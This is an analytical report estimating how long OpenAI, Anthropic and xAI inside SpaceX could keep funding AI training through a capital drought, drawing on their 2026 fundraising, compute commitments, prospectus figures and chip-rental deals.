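OpenAI's capital expenditure was only $46 million in the first quarter, and at the end of March it had no debt and less than $750 million of lease liabilities, according to *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026). Alphabet could close its funding gap by building fewer data centers, but OpenAI rents its computing and has almost no construction of its own to postpone.

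### Reconciling the computing totals

In a July 2026 presentation for a computing deal, later reported by the *Financial Times*, OpenAI forecast $856 billion of spending on computing power and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030 and negative free cash flow of $278 billion over the same period. The cash flow forecast had improved since May, when it was about minus $305 billion, even though OpenAI's computing plans have grown since February (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*).

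Several other totals have appeared in public, and they measure different things.

| Date | Total | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | $1.4 trillion | Chief executive Sam Altman's count of infrastructure commitments over about eight years |
| February 2026 | $600bn | Target for spending on compute until 2030 |
| End of March 2026 | $665bn | Purchase commitments that do not appear as debt, mostly for compute |
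| July 2026 | $856bn | Planned spending on compute and infrastructure, 2026–2030 |
| December 2026 | $750bn | Estimated compute commitments through 2030 |

The $600 billion and $856 billion figures are plans, while the $665 billion and $750 billion figures are what OpenAI has promised its suppliers. Stan notes that the February plan covered compute and the July plan also covered infrastructure, so part of the increase may come from a change in what was counted.

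If OpenAI pays the whole $856 billion itself, its customers will have to supply at least $578 billion of that over five years, plus more to cover staff and other costs. If customers paid 10% less than that minimum and OpenAI's costs stayed the same, it would need another $58 billion from investors, more than it expects to burn in 2026. Partners may reduce the burden by paying for some of the infrastructure.

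Most of OpenAI's $750 billion of commitments fall due after 2027. Its forecasts for 2027 imply cash spending of about $145 billion, made up of $105 billion of revenue and $40 billion of burn. Even if all of that went toward the commitments, OpenAI would still owe more than $190 billion a year on average from 2028 to 2030. A drought that began in 2028 would therefore be much harder for it to survive than one that began in 2027.

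### A large round in March and a difficult one in autumn

OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment in February 2026 and closed the round on March 31 with $122 billion, at a valuation of $852 billion. The total includes money that investors had promised but not yet paid. Amazon committed $50 billion, of which it would pay $15 billion at the start and the other $35 billion once OpenAI met certain conditions. SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, committed $30 billion in three equal payments due in April, July and October. Nvidia committed $30 billion, and other investors made up the remaining $12 billion.

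If Nvidia and the smaller investors paid in full when the round closed, OpenAI had received about $77 billion by the end of September and $87 billion by early October, not counting Amazon's conditional $35 billion. Press reports in February linked Amazon's conditions to events such as a stock market listing. If those reports were right, OpenAI might not get that money in a drought, because it could not easily list its shares when investors were refusing to buy them.

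In June OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing, which a source quoted by Reuters said could come as early as September. By August it had postponed the listing until 2027, and it now plans to list in the first half of that year. According to *OpenAI's Fundraising Efforts Sputter and Stall* (Tangermann, 2026), chief financial officer Sarah Friar told staff not to worry if Anthropic went first, because "we are running our own race".

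OpenAI instead set out in September to raise $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. During the fundraising, its revenue figures lost credibility. In October it reported about $50 billion in annualized revenue, which projects a year's revenue from recent sales. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that it had told investors $70 billion a month earlier. Axios later reported that the higher figure counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does, so the difference did not come from a loss of customers.

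At the end of October, when commitments were due, some investors reduced their planned investments. OpenAI cut its fundraising target to at most $20 billion and its valuation to $1.25 trillion. By then it had secured about $11 billion in a round led by investors from the United Arab Emirates and the investment firm Coatue, according to *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026). At the rate OpenAI was probably burning cash, $11 billion would last about two months.

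A month later the round was still open. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* that one financial adviser told the *Financial Times* that no wealthy clients had shown interest, and described "lots of arm twisting" of existing investors. Anthropic's share sale had given investors another way to fund a frontier lab. An investor in both companies called OpenAI the "biggest loser" from that sale, according to Landymore (2026) in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble*.

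These troubles are milder than an equity drought. The $1.25 trillion valuation is still 47% higher than March's, and OpenAI might find more buyers if it asked for less. At March's valuation, a $20 billion sale would give new investors about 2.3% of the company instead of 1.6%, which is a small stake to give up for four months of spending. OpenAI may be reluctant because a lower price would reduce the value of its employees' shares and set a lower starting point for the listing. Two investors told the *Financial Times* that OpenAI might have to list below $1.25 trillion anyway.

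For OpenAI, borrowing is a poor substitute for investment. The company plans to use debt markets but has no credit rating from the major agencies. If it borrowed enough to cover its forecast burn for 2027 at 10% interest, in line with the double-digit yields on some AI infrastructure debt in October, it would owe $4 billion a year in interest. When the March round closed, OpenAI also had an unused revolving credit line of about $4.7 billion, which it could draw on and repay as needed. The full amount would cover less than a month at the late-2026 rate.

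### How long the money would last

OpenAI told *The Wall Street Journal* that it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026). That figure may include promised payments and other assets as well as cash.

The terms of the March round suggest that the distinction matters. OpenAI burned roughly $29 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and received about $77 billion from the round. To hold $130 billion in cash at the end of September, it would have had to start the year with about $82 billion, twice the size of its 2025 funding round. If Amazon had already paid its other $35 billion, OpenAI would have started with a more plausible $47 billion. Otherwise, much of the $130 billion was probably not cash.

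A cautious estimate of OpenAI's funds at the start of 2027 is about $80 billion. It starts with the $130 billion and subtracts the $45 billion that Amazon and SoftBank might still have owed at the end of September, which leaves $85 billion. It then adds SoftBank's October payment and subtracts $16 billion for the fourth quarter's cash burn. A generous estimate is about $140 billion. It counts the whole $130 billion as cash, adds SoftBank's October payment, the $11 billion from the autumn round and the credit line, and subtracts the same burn.

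The runway also depends on revenue. OpenAI's forecast burn of $85 billion for 2026 and 2027 combined leaves $193 billion of the July total for 2028 through 2030, or about $64 billion a year. The table's first row uses that average from 2028 onward, and the other rows hold the burn constant.

| From January 2027 | Yearly burn | Runway with $80bn | Runway with $140bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI meets its forecasts | $40bn, then $64bn | 1.6 years | 2.6 years |
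| Burn stays at the late-2026 rate | $65bn | 1.2 years | 2.2 years |
| Revenue stays at $50bn a year, with spending as planned for 2027 | $95bn | 0.8 years | 1.5 years |

The last row is the most worrying, and OpenAI's autumn revenue made it more plausible. Annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, almost the same as in September. Radar Digital reports that revenue was nearly 20% below the company's own expectations for the quarter. If revenue stayed there, OpenAI would probably not keep spending $145 billion a year, since with fewer new customers it would need less serving compute. How much it could save would depend on its contracts.

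### What OpenAI could delay or renegotiate

OpenAI describes its computing plans as adjustable, and it could most easily cut spending it has not yet committed to. The $856 billion in the July plan exceeds the reported commitments by $106 billion. If both figures cover the same kinds of spending, OpenAI could save less than that by signing no more contracts, because the $856 billion includes money for 2026 that it has already spent.

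That saving would be enough in some cases. OpenAI's forecasts imply that it will burn about $168 billion from 2027 through 2029. If it started with $140 billion, it would need to save $28 billion, which it could probably do by cutting back on new contracts. If it started with $80 billion, it would need to save $88 billion and would almost certainly have to ask its suppliers for help.

Some of the commitments may also not be binding. *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* (Kitson, 2026) reports that critics have questioned the reliability of the company's non-binding spending commitments. Such commitments worry suppliers, who may never receive the money, but they would help OpenAI in a drought because it could back out of them.

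OpenAI has already changed several of its plans. Its February target of $600 billion was lower than Altman's $1.4 trillion, though it also covered a shorter period. Nvidia had proposed investing up to $100 billion as OpenAI installed its chips, but instead invested $30 billion in the March round. In March 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI and Oracle had dropped a plan to expand their data center campus in Abilene, Texas, after long talks over financing and OpenAI's changing needs. OpenAI said it would put the extra capacity elsewhere. The following month it paused a data center project in Britain, citing energy costs and regulation.

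These changes all affected early-stage plans. They show that OpenAI can postpone projects before it is fully committed, but they are weak evidence that a supplier would accept less money for a finished data center full of chips. The supplier might agree if it had no other customer for the capacity, but while demand for computing was strong, it could rent the chips to one of OpenAI's rivals instead.

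OpenAI could also delay payment for capacity it already uses. Paying Microsoft a month later would free about $3.3 billion, but only once, and OpenAI would use that up in less than three weeks at its late-2026 burn rate.

OpenAI shut down its video model, Sora, in 2026 and concentrated on products for developers and businesses. Such cuts save less money than they seem to, because if OpenAI has to pay for the same chips anyway, closing a product mainly frees those chips for other work.

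### What the revenue forecast would have to achieve

OpenAI responds to doubts about its finances by citing its growth. It told investors that annualized revenue had risen 70% during the third quarter and that its number of business customers had doubled. It reports 1.2 billion weekly users and nearly 100 million paying subscribers. Its forecast of $105 billion for 2027 depends on this growth continuing.

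For revenue to total $105 billion in 2027, annualized revenue would have to grow by about 12% every month, from $50 billion to more than $190 billion by the end of the year. OpenAI has recently come close to that rate, averaging about 11% a month over the summer, when revenue rose 70%, and the two flat months that followed. It would have to keep up that pace for another year, from a much larger base. Advertising could help eventually, since most users pay nothing, but in August it was bringing in only about $1 billion a year.

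Even if OpenAI meets the forecast, it expects to burn $40 billion in 2027. It could cover that from its reserves without raising new money. To stop depending on outside capital, it would have to keep its total cash spending to $105 billion. It was probably already spending at a rate of about $115 billion a year at the end of 2026, so it would have to cut spending slightly while its annualized revenue almost quadrupled.

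Whether that is possible depends largely on how much it costs to serve each customer. In 2025 OpenAI's direct cost of providing its services was 57 cents per dollar of revenue. If that ratio still held, serving customers would cost about $20 billion in 2026 and $60 billion in 2027. To break even in 2027, the company would have to cut all other spending, including research, from about $60 billion to $45 billion.

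To keep its other spending at the 2026 level, OpenAI would have to reduce serving costs to about 43 cents per dollar. More efficient models and chips could achieve this, but the price cuts that helped OpenAI grow over the summer make it harder. OpenAI would also have to hold its research budget steady while its rivals increased theirs. In its July plan, however, average cash burn from 2028 to 2030 is about 60% higher than the forecast for 2027.

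## Anthropic

Anthropic could probably keep training through a longer investment drought than OpenAI could, because it sold a lot of stock while investors were eager to buy and has spent little of the money. At the start of 2027 it should have about $260 billion in cash, investments and available credit. If its revenue stopped growing but did not fall, that would cover its bills until roughly the end of 2030. The danger is that Anthropic has promised its suppliers about $900 billion, while most of its customers can leave at short notice.

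### How the reserve grew

Anthropic relied on investors' money until 2025. Its revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to *Anthropic's S-1, more on "Mo' Money & Mo' Problems"* (Parekh, 2026). The October 2026 prospectus shows revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Operations generated $3.93 billion in cash over those six months, after using $1.5 billion in the same months of 2025. Capital expenditure was $482 million, which Tully found surprisingly small.

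However, very little of the reserve came from customers. Share sales and other financing brought in $110.8 billion in the first half of 2026, about 28 times as much as operations did. The largest round, in May, raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion.

At the end of June, Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, out of $141.1 billion it had raised since its founding. (Tully gives a lower figure, $122 billion.) Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company has spent very little money. The $9.4 billion difference between what it had raised and what it held is less than OpenAI probably burned in the last quarter of 2026.

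### An $80.7 billion loss that used little cash

Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was nearly five times its revenue. Most of the loss, $72.4 billion, came from revaluing convertible notes. Revaluing its agreements to issue notes added $8.8 billion, and its operating loss was $693 million. These total $81.9 billion, about $1.2 billion more than the net loss, so other income must have offset the difference.

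The other shareholders bear the cost of the notes, because their stakes shrink when the notes become shares. Mowshowitz points out that the notes have in effect already converted. One exception is $6.2 billion of older notes held by Amazon, which did not convert because of a cap on Amazon's ownership. Zinner explains that Anthropic may have to repay these in cash or give up payments that Amazon owes it. That would take about 2% of Anthropic's reserve.

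The operating loss also overstates what the business cost in cash. Excluding stock-based compensation and some other non-cash items, Anthropic had an operating profit of $1.62 billion. The rest of its $3.93 billion in operating cash flow probably came from interest and the timing of payments, such as customers paying in advance.

### A weaker third quarter

Revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, to $17.0 billion, a sharp slowdown from 144% growth in the second. Anthropic also went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. According to the amended prospectus, quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), the two main reasons were $5.0 billion of compute bought on expensive short-term contracts and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations to charity.

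Without the donation charge, Anthropic would have had an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. With stock pay also excluded, profit rose slightly in dollars but fell from 19% to 15% of revenue, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The company had another large net loss, $23.3 billion, again mostly from revaluing its notes.

Price cuts and contract discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. They explain little of the slowdown, since revenue would have grown by 52% without them. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown to several poorly received models and a strong one from OpenAI. He also mentions claims that business customers use less AI in summer, and he expects growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter.

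At the end of September, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. The June figure of $131.7 billion did not include credit, so the difference between the two does not measure how much cash the business generated over the summer.

### What the November share sale raised

Anthropic first planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). AsiaOne's *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $105b offering* (2026) reports that strong demand let it enlarge the sale by about 19% and price the shares at $83, which valued the company at roughly $1.5 trillion. The banks that ran the sale then used their option to buy another 147 million shares. Separately, AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC bought $26.0 billion of non-voting shares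 at the same price.

News reports gave different totals depending on which of these sales they counted. The $107.3 billion figure comes from *Anthropic raises $107.3bn in the biggest IPO ever* (Stanciuc, 2026), which was published before the banks used their option. The final figures come from Anthropic (2026).

| Total | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $81.3bn | The base offering of 980 million shares |
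| $93.5bn | The base offering and the banks' extra shares |
| $107.3bn | The base offering and the separate sale to the seven companies |
| $119.5bn | All three |
| $117.6bn | All three, minus the $2.0bn that went to existing shareholders who sold |

Only the last figure is money for Anthropic, before the banks' fees. Adding it to September's $146.6 billion gives $264 billion. The fees and fourth-quarter spending will probably reduce that by a few billion dollars, so $260 billion is a reasonable estimate for the start of 2027.

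### Compute efficiency

Anthropic measures what it calls compute efficiency, which is revenue divided by the cost of compute and infrastructure. The cost includes developing new models as well as serving customers. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $11.6 billion and compute costs of $5.6 billion, a ratio of 2.08.

| Quarter | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute efficiency |
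|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | $0.4bn | $0.9bn | 0.40 |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.7bn | $3.4bn | 1.4 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6bn | $5.6bn | 2.08 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0bn | almost $10bn | about 1.7 |

Anthropic would not break even at a ratio of 1, because it also has to pay its staff and other bills. Excluding stock pay and donations, those costs were about $4.4 billion in the third quarter, or roughly $18 billion a year at that rate.

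The ratio rose so quickly because Anthropic had ordered its capacity in advance. When more customers came, revenue rose while much of the compute bill stayed the same. If revenue fell, much of that bill would remain. Serving customers cost Anthropic only about 15 cents per dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026, so it would save at most about 15 cents for each dollar of revenue it lost, and nothing if it still had to pay for the idle chips.

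### Commitments of $630 billion to $900 billion

Published totals for Anthropic's compute commitments vary widely, partly because it kept signing contracts and partly because the contracts bind it to different degrees.

| Total | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $441bn | The non-cancellable 70% of seven large contracts |
| $630bn | The same seven contracts in full |
| About $800bn | Commitments to each partner, added up from the October prospectus |
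| $900.9bn | All purchase and lease obligations in the November 10 amendment, mostly for compute |

At the end of June, Anthropic had $265.6 billion of minimum purchase commitments and $321.4 billion of leases that had not started, according to Global Data Center Hub. Anthropic later added about $245 billion in new or amended agreements. Together these come to $832 billion, but the categories overlap, so the total is only a rough check on the other figures.

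Rijo (2026) reports in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* that the largest group of leases is for $161.2 billion of equipment from Broadcom. Anthropic can end its agreements with Amazon, Google and Microsoft only if the supplier seriously breaches them and doesn't fix the breach, though it can also cancel capacity that Microsoft never delivers. The capacity it rents from SpaceX probably makes up most of the $189 billion that it could cancel from the seven contracts.

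The timing of the payments matters more for a drought than the total. EconoTimes reports that $451.6 billion of the $900.9 billion falls before the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. Taking that $451.6 billion to include the $70.7 billion due in the year from October 2026, and spreading the payments evenly within each period, gives this schedule:

| Period | Payments per year |
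|---|---|
| 2027 | $82bn |
| 2028–2030 | $117bn |
| 2031–2045 | $30bn |

The actual payments will probably rise and fall more gradually. Payments in 2031 are likely to be much more than $30 billion, since the minimums owed to Google and Microsoft run until 2033.

If revenue stayed at its third-quarter rate of $68 billion a year, Anthropic would owe more for compute in 2027 than it took in from customers. Its compute efficiency would fall to about 0.8 that year and about 0.6 from 2028.

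### Customers who can leave

About 80% of Anthropic's first-half revenue came from businesses that pay by usage, according to Kahn. At the end of June, customers had signed contracts for $10.8 billion of future revenue, which is less than two months of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic's obligations are more than 80 times the contracted amount.

So far, customers have mostly stayed and spent more. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%, which means customers from a year earlier now spend about nine times as much in total. More than 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 over the past year, up from 950 a year earlier, and about 250 spent more than $10 million. With so many large customers, Anthropic does not depend heavily on any one of them.

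But these figures come from a period when the whole market was growing rapidly, and customers who increased their spending ninefold in a year under flexible contracts could also cut it quickly. A recession, or a better or cheaper model from a rival, could lead thousands of them to do so at once. Anthropic is trying to reduce this risk by offering discounts to businesses that sign non-cancellable multi-year contracts with minimum spending. If many accept, its revenue will become more predictable but somewhat lower for the same usage.

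### Amodei on ordering too early

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at the DealBook Summit in December 2025 that Anthropic must order computing power years ahead, when it can only guess what customers will be paying by the time the chips are running. The company may lose customers to competitors if it orders too little, or not earn enough to pay for the capacity if it orders too much. Amodei said Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, meaning it expects to do better about nine times out of ten.

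Outsiders cannot easily check whether Anthropic has kept to this rule, because the rule depends on the company's own forecasts. At the end of 2025, its minimum purchase commitments and leases that had not started totaled about $105 billion, nearly 13 times its annualized fourth-quarter revenue. The $900.9 billion in the November amendment is about 13 times its annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026. By this rough measure, Anthropic's commitments have grown only slightly faster than its revenue.

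The same ratio is riskier now, however. Revenue more than doubled in each of the two quarters after Amodei spoke, but growth has since slowed to 47%, and Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it will slow further. But the company's reserve now equals about 29% of its commitments, up from roughly 17% at the end of 2025.

Ordering too little compute is also a risk for the company. It told investors that it has underestimated its needs in the past and that demand has consistently exceeded its capacity. The $5.0 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter was partly a result of ordering too cautiously earlier.

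### Toward its own chips

Anthropic has begun to arrange some of its own infrastructure under a program called Anthropic Direct. Partners find the land and power and run the data centers, while Anthropic leases or in some cases buys the chips. The first site opened in 2026. Forlini reports that Anthropic expects long-term savings and wants to depend less on cloud companies that compete with it and might put their own AI products first.

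The program lets Anthropic commit to a building first and to the chips later. Tully estimates that chips and other equipment make up around 80% of a data center's cost, so Anthropic could avoid most of the expense if a drought began between the two decisions. Anthropic normally orders compute 12 to 18 months before it needs it.

But Anthropic might still have to pay for the empty building and its electricity. Some of its power and data center agreements last 20 years, four times as long as its chip leases from Broadcom. They include payments Anthropic can't cancel and prices that rise every year, and Anthropic has to cover any increase in fuel costs, with no cap.

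Buying chips would also use up the reserve faster than leasing them. Epoch AI estimates that computing hardware for one gigawatt costs about $30 billion, which is more than a tenth of what Anthropic has. But once Anthropic owned the chips, it could keep training on them cheaply, as Google can.

Anthropic can delay some of its rent for leased chips by borrowing from Broadcom, which will provide up to $42 billion by buying Anthropic's notes. The notes carry 9% interest, which is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). If Anthropic borrowed $10 billion this way and interest compounded once a year, it would owe $15.4 billion after five years.

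### How long the reserve would last

The table below starts with $260 billion in January 2027 and assumes no new capital. Each year it adds revenue, then subtracts the scheduled commitments and Anthropic's other costs. Those other costs stay at $18 billion a year if revenue is flat or falling, and grow at the same rate as revenue if it rises.

The first two rows depend on an assumption about expected growth. There is no company forecast for 2027, so the best substitute is the third quarter's growth rate of 47%. The first row assumes that revenue grows at a constant half of that rate each quarter until the end of 2027, then stays flat. The second row assumes that the growth rate halves every quarter.

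| Revenue | 2027 | Each year, 2028–2030 | Reserve at end of 2028 | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows at half the latest rate through 2027 | $146bn | $195bn | $313bn | Still growing in 2030 |
| Growth rate halves every quarter | $100bn | $105bn | $212bn | Past 2030, with about $130bn left |
| Flat | $68bn | $68bn | $161bn | Past 2030, with $27bn left |
| Falls 30% and stays there | $48bn | $48bn | $121bn | Until May 2030 |
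| Falls 50% and stays there | $34bn | $34bn | $93bn | Until the end of 2029 |

The flat case leaves Anthropic little room for error. If employees demanded cash instead of stock, it would cost about $4.4 billion a year and leave only $9 billion at the end of 2030. Anthropic also expects to pay $125–150 billion for additional Google chips between 2028 and 2031, which it did not include in the commitments table in its October prospectus. If those payments are in addition to the scheduled ones, Anthropic would run out of money in spring 2030.

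At 4% interest, the reserve would also earn about $10 billion in the first year. Broadcom's notes could cover more than seven months of the $67 billion yearly shortfall in the flat case, but Anthropic would have to repay them. Canceling the SpaceX capacity agreements could save tens of billions of dollars if the schedule counts them in full.

Anthropic could therefore easily withstand an equity drought. It would not need to sell shares for years, and it could still borrow. According to Dina, it already plans to use debt markets to pay for growth.

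Anthropic could also survive a full capital freeze of three or four years if customers kept paying at the current rate. Its training might even expand, because the capacity it has contracted for in 2027 costs about twice its rate of compute spending in late 2026. If suppliers delivered late because they could not borrow, Anthropic's reserve would last longer, but the company would have fewer chips for later models.

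Anthropic might not survive an investment freeze if its revenue also fell. It could lose half its revenue and still pay its bills for almost three years, which is probably longer than OpenAI could last even if OpenAI met its own forecasts. But if revenue were still that low when the reserve ran out, Anthropic would face a shortfall of about $101 billion a year. Canceling all its uncommitted research would not close that gap, so it would need its suppliers to accept less money.

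Anthropic would also be more vulnerable if the drought came later. Mowshowitz expects the company to need more compute than it has ordered. If it used half its reserve to buy chips in 2027 and its revenue then fell by 50% at the start of 2028, the remaining $130 billion would last less than 16 months.

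## xAI inside SpaceX

xAI no longer has to find investors for each new Grok model. It belongs to SpaceX, which owns large data centers and earns money from satellite internet and from renting chips to other AI developers. SpaceX could probably train Grok for years without new capital if it built data centers more slowly. At the pace of the third quarter of 2026, its cash would last less than a year. Much of its income also comes from renting rivals the chips that Grok could otherwise use.

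### From private rounds to a public company

Before the merger, xAI raised $6 billion from private investors in May 2024, another $6 billion that December and $20 billion in January 2026. On February 2, 2026, SpaceX announced that it was acquiring the company, according to PitchBook (2026). SpaceX's *S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, gives a technical reason for the merger: reusable rockets and cheap satellites could carry large amounts of AI computing into orbit.

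The more immediate benefit for xAI was money. SpaceX listed its shares in June and received about $85.7 billion after fees, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The lower figure of $75 billion probably excludes the extra 15% that banks can usually sell, which would bring the total to about $86 billion. SpaceX also sold $25 billion of bonds. At the end of June it had $93.5 billion in cash and $6.5 billion in marketable securities, according to The Primer Desk, against about $39.3 billion of debt and finance leases, according to XTB.

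SpaceX needed the money because the combined company was burning cash faster and faster. Stock Analysis' *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. (SPCX)* lists free cash flow of $0.1 billion in 2023, minus $5.4 billion in 2024 and minus $14.0 billion in 2025. In the first quarter of 2026, SpaceX generated $1.05 billion from operations and spent $10.11 billion on capex, according to Weiss Ratings. Peers writes in *SpaceX Reports Lots of Red Ink and Makes Big Promises* that the company then burned $16 billion in the second quarter, about twice its revenue.

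### What Starlink can pay for

Starlink, the satellite internet service, was SpaceX's only profitable business in the second quarter, when the AI business lost $1.26 billion, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*. In the third quarter, the AI business made an operating profit of $431 million and was larger than Starlink. Most of the other figures come from Gerut's *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (2026) and EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026).

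| July–September 2026 | Revenue | Operating income | Capex |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | $7.6bn | $0.4bn | $16.4bn |
| Starlink, other connectivity and rockets | $7.0bn | $2.4bn | $3.1bn |
| SpaceX as a whole | $14.6bn | $2.8bn | $19.6bn |

The older businesses spent more on their own equipment than they earned in operating income. Operating income is measured after depreciation, so they may still have had some cash to spare, but far less than $16.4 billion. They may have even less in future. Analysts expect annual capital spending on connectivity to rise from $4.2 billion in 2025 to $22.8 billion in 2028, according to Gerut.

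Starlink's income would cover much more if SpaceX only had to run the chips it already owns. In Epoch AI's model, a one-gigawatt data center costs about $0.9 billion a year to run. SpaceX's connectivity business had operating income of $2.4 billion in a single quarter. Even if investors and lenders gave SpaceX nothing, it could afford electricity and staff for a frontier training program. Before the merger, xAI had no comparable income.

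### How long the cash would last

SpaceX's third-quarter *Form 10-Q* (2026) shows $51.3 billion in cash at the end of September, $42 billion less than in June. Capital spending accounts for less than half of the drop. SpaceX may also have moved cash into marketable securities, repaid debt or paid for acquisitions.

SpaceX's operations probably generated about $5 billion in cash during the quarter. They had generated roughly $2.4 billion in the second quarter, estimated as capex minus cash burn, and operating income then improved by $2.9 billion.

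The table below starts with $51.3 billion, assumes no new capital, and leaves out debt repayments. Halving AI capex would reduce SpaceX's total capex from $19.6 billion to $11.4 billion a quarter.

| Operating cash flow per quarter | Cash lasts at current capex | Cash lasts if AI capex halves | Cash left after a year if AI capex halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5bn, the third-quarter estimate | 11 months | 2 years | $26bn |
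| $9bn, with Anthropic paying its full rent | 15 months | More than 5 years | $42bn |
| $0, with no rent from Anthropic | 8 months | 14 months | $6bn |

These figures may understate how long SpaceX could keep building. If it put all the cash it did not burn over the summer into securities, its reserve was about $85 billion, and it could have kept building at the same pace for about a year and a half. If it stopped building AI data centers, even $5 billion a quarter would cover the rest of its capex.

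However, SpaceX's plans would cost far more than it currently spends. Musk has said the company will have up to 10 gigawatts of computing power by the end of 2027, according to Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026). Epoch AI puts the typical cost at $44 billion per gigawatt, so 10 gigawatts would cost $440 billion. SpaceX's AI capex of about $66 billion a year would pay for 1.5 gigawatts a year. Gerut reports that analysts expect total capex to reach $197.4 billion in 2028 and debt to reach $350 billion in 2029, so the plan depends far more on borrowing than on Starlink's earnings.

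Some of those lenders have already hesitated. The autumn's turbulence reopened talks over the price of a $40 billion financing plan that SpaceX was negotiating for Nvidia chips, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed by EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports $19.593 Billion in Third-Quarter Capital Spending* (2026). The expected yield was 7.75%, which would cost $3.1 billion a year on the full amount. SpaceX could still sell shares if investors wanted them. The company was worth about $2 trillion at October's share price, so issuing 1% more shares would raise about $20 billion, enough for roughly three months of capital spending. If investors stopped buying shares, SpaceX would depend on the lenders, and if lending stopped too, it would have to give up the 10-gigawatt target.

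### Rent from Anthropic and Google

Anthropic, a rival of xAI, is SpaceX's largest customer. In May 2026 it agreed to rent chips in two data centers, Colossus and Colossus II, for $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. At that price, Anthropic would have supplied about half of SpaceX's AI revenue in the third quarter. After three months, either company could end the lease on 90 days' notice.

The companies have since enlarged the lease. By late September it was worth up to $84.5 billion, according to Reuters reporting relayed by 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026). A month later it was worth up to $120.5 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' comparison of the two companies' filings in *Anthropic and SpaceX* (2026). Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity in December.

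Either side can still leave on 90 days' notice, but no earlier than April 2027 under one agreement and the end of May under the other. Musk wrote in May 2026 that SpaceX had requested the short term.

In its quarterly report, SpaceX attributes 34.5% of its revenue, or about $5.03 billion, to an unnamed "Customer B", which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. That amount is two-thirds of SpaceX's AI revenue and is consistent with a lease whose monthly rent was rising from $1.25 billion toward $3.1 billion.

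Google also rents chips from SpaceX, for $920 million a month according to SpaceX's filing (Kowalski, 2026, *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*) or roughly $800 million according to *The New York Times* (Faisal, 2026, *Musk Admits SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI*). Either side can end the deal on 90 days' notice from 2027, though Musk says Google wants more compute. Reflection AI, a smaller developer, agreed to pay SpaceX $150 million a month through 2029 (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*).

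Google cannot have paid full rent throughout the third quarter. Advertising brought in $0.5 billion of AI revenue and Anthropic about $5.0 billion, which leaves $2.0 billion for Google, Reflection, Grok subscriptions and Cursor, the coding software company that SpaceX bought in August. Three months of Google's full rent would be at least $2.4 billion. Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, puts rent from those two companies at more than half of SpaceX's income. That is too high for the third quarter but will probably be true once both pay in full. Anthropic, Google and Reflection would then pay about $12 billion a quarter, more than 80% of SpaceX's total revenue from July to September.

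The same $2.0 billion shows how little Grok earns. Even if Google and Reflection had paid nothing, Grok's subscriptions and Cursor together would have brought in less than half of what Anthropic paid in rent.

### Renting out chips or training on them

Renting out the first data center may not have set Grok back much. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites Bloomberg reporting that SpaceX had trouble connecting Colossus to its other sites because of delays between the sites and mismatched chips. A data center that works poorly for one large training run can still be useful to a tenant for other work.

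The later leases probably took chips that xAI could have used. The June terms covered about 325,000 chips, which works out to roughly $3,850 per chip per month, or $5.30 an hour. At that price, $3.1 billion a month would rent about 800,000 chips. The true number may be much lower, because newer chips rent for more. SpaceX planned to have more than a million chips at Colossus II by the end of 2026, so Anthropic may be renting a large part of SpaceX's best equipment.

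At these prices, SpaceX would give up as much as $2.5 billion in rent to train a model the size of Grok 4. The run would take about 470 million H100-hours, which the fleet that Anthropic rented in June could complete in about two months, or sooner on its newer chips. If capital froze while demand for computing stayed strong, SpaceX would need that rent to keep building, so it would be under pressure from its own budget to train less.

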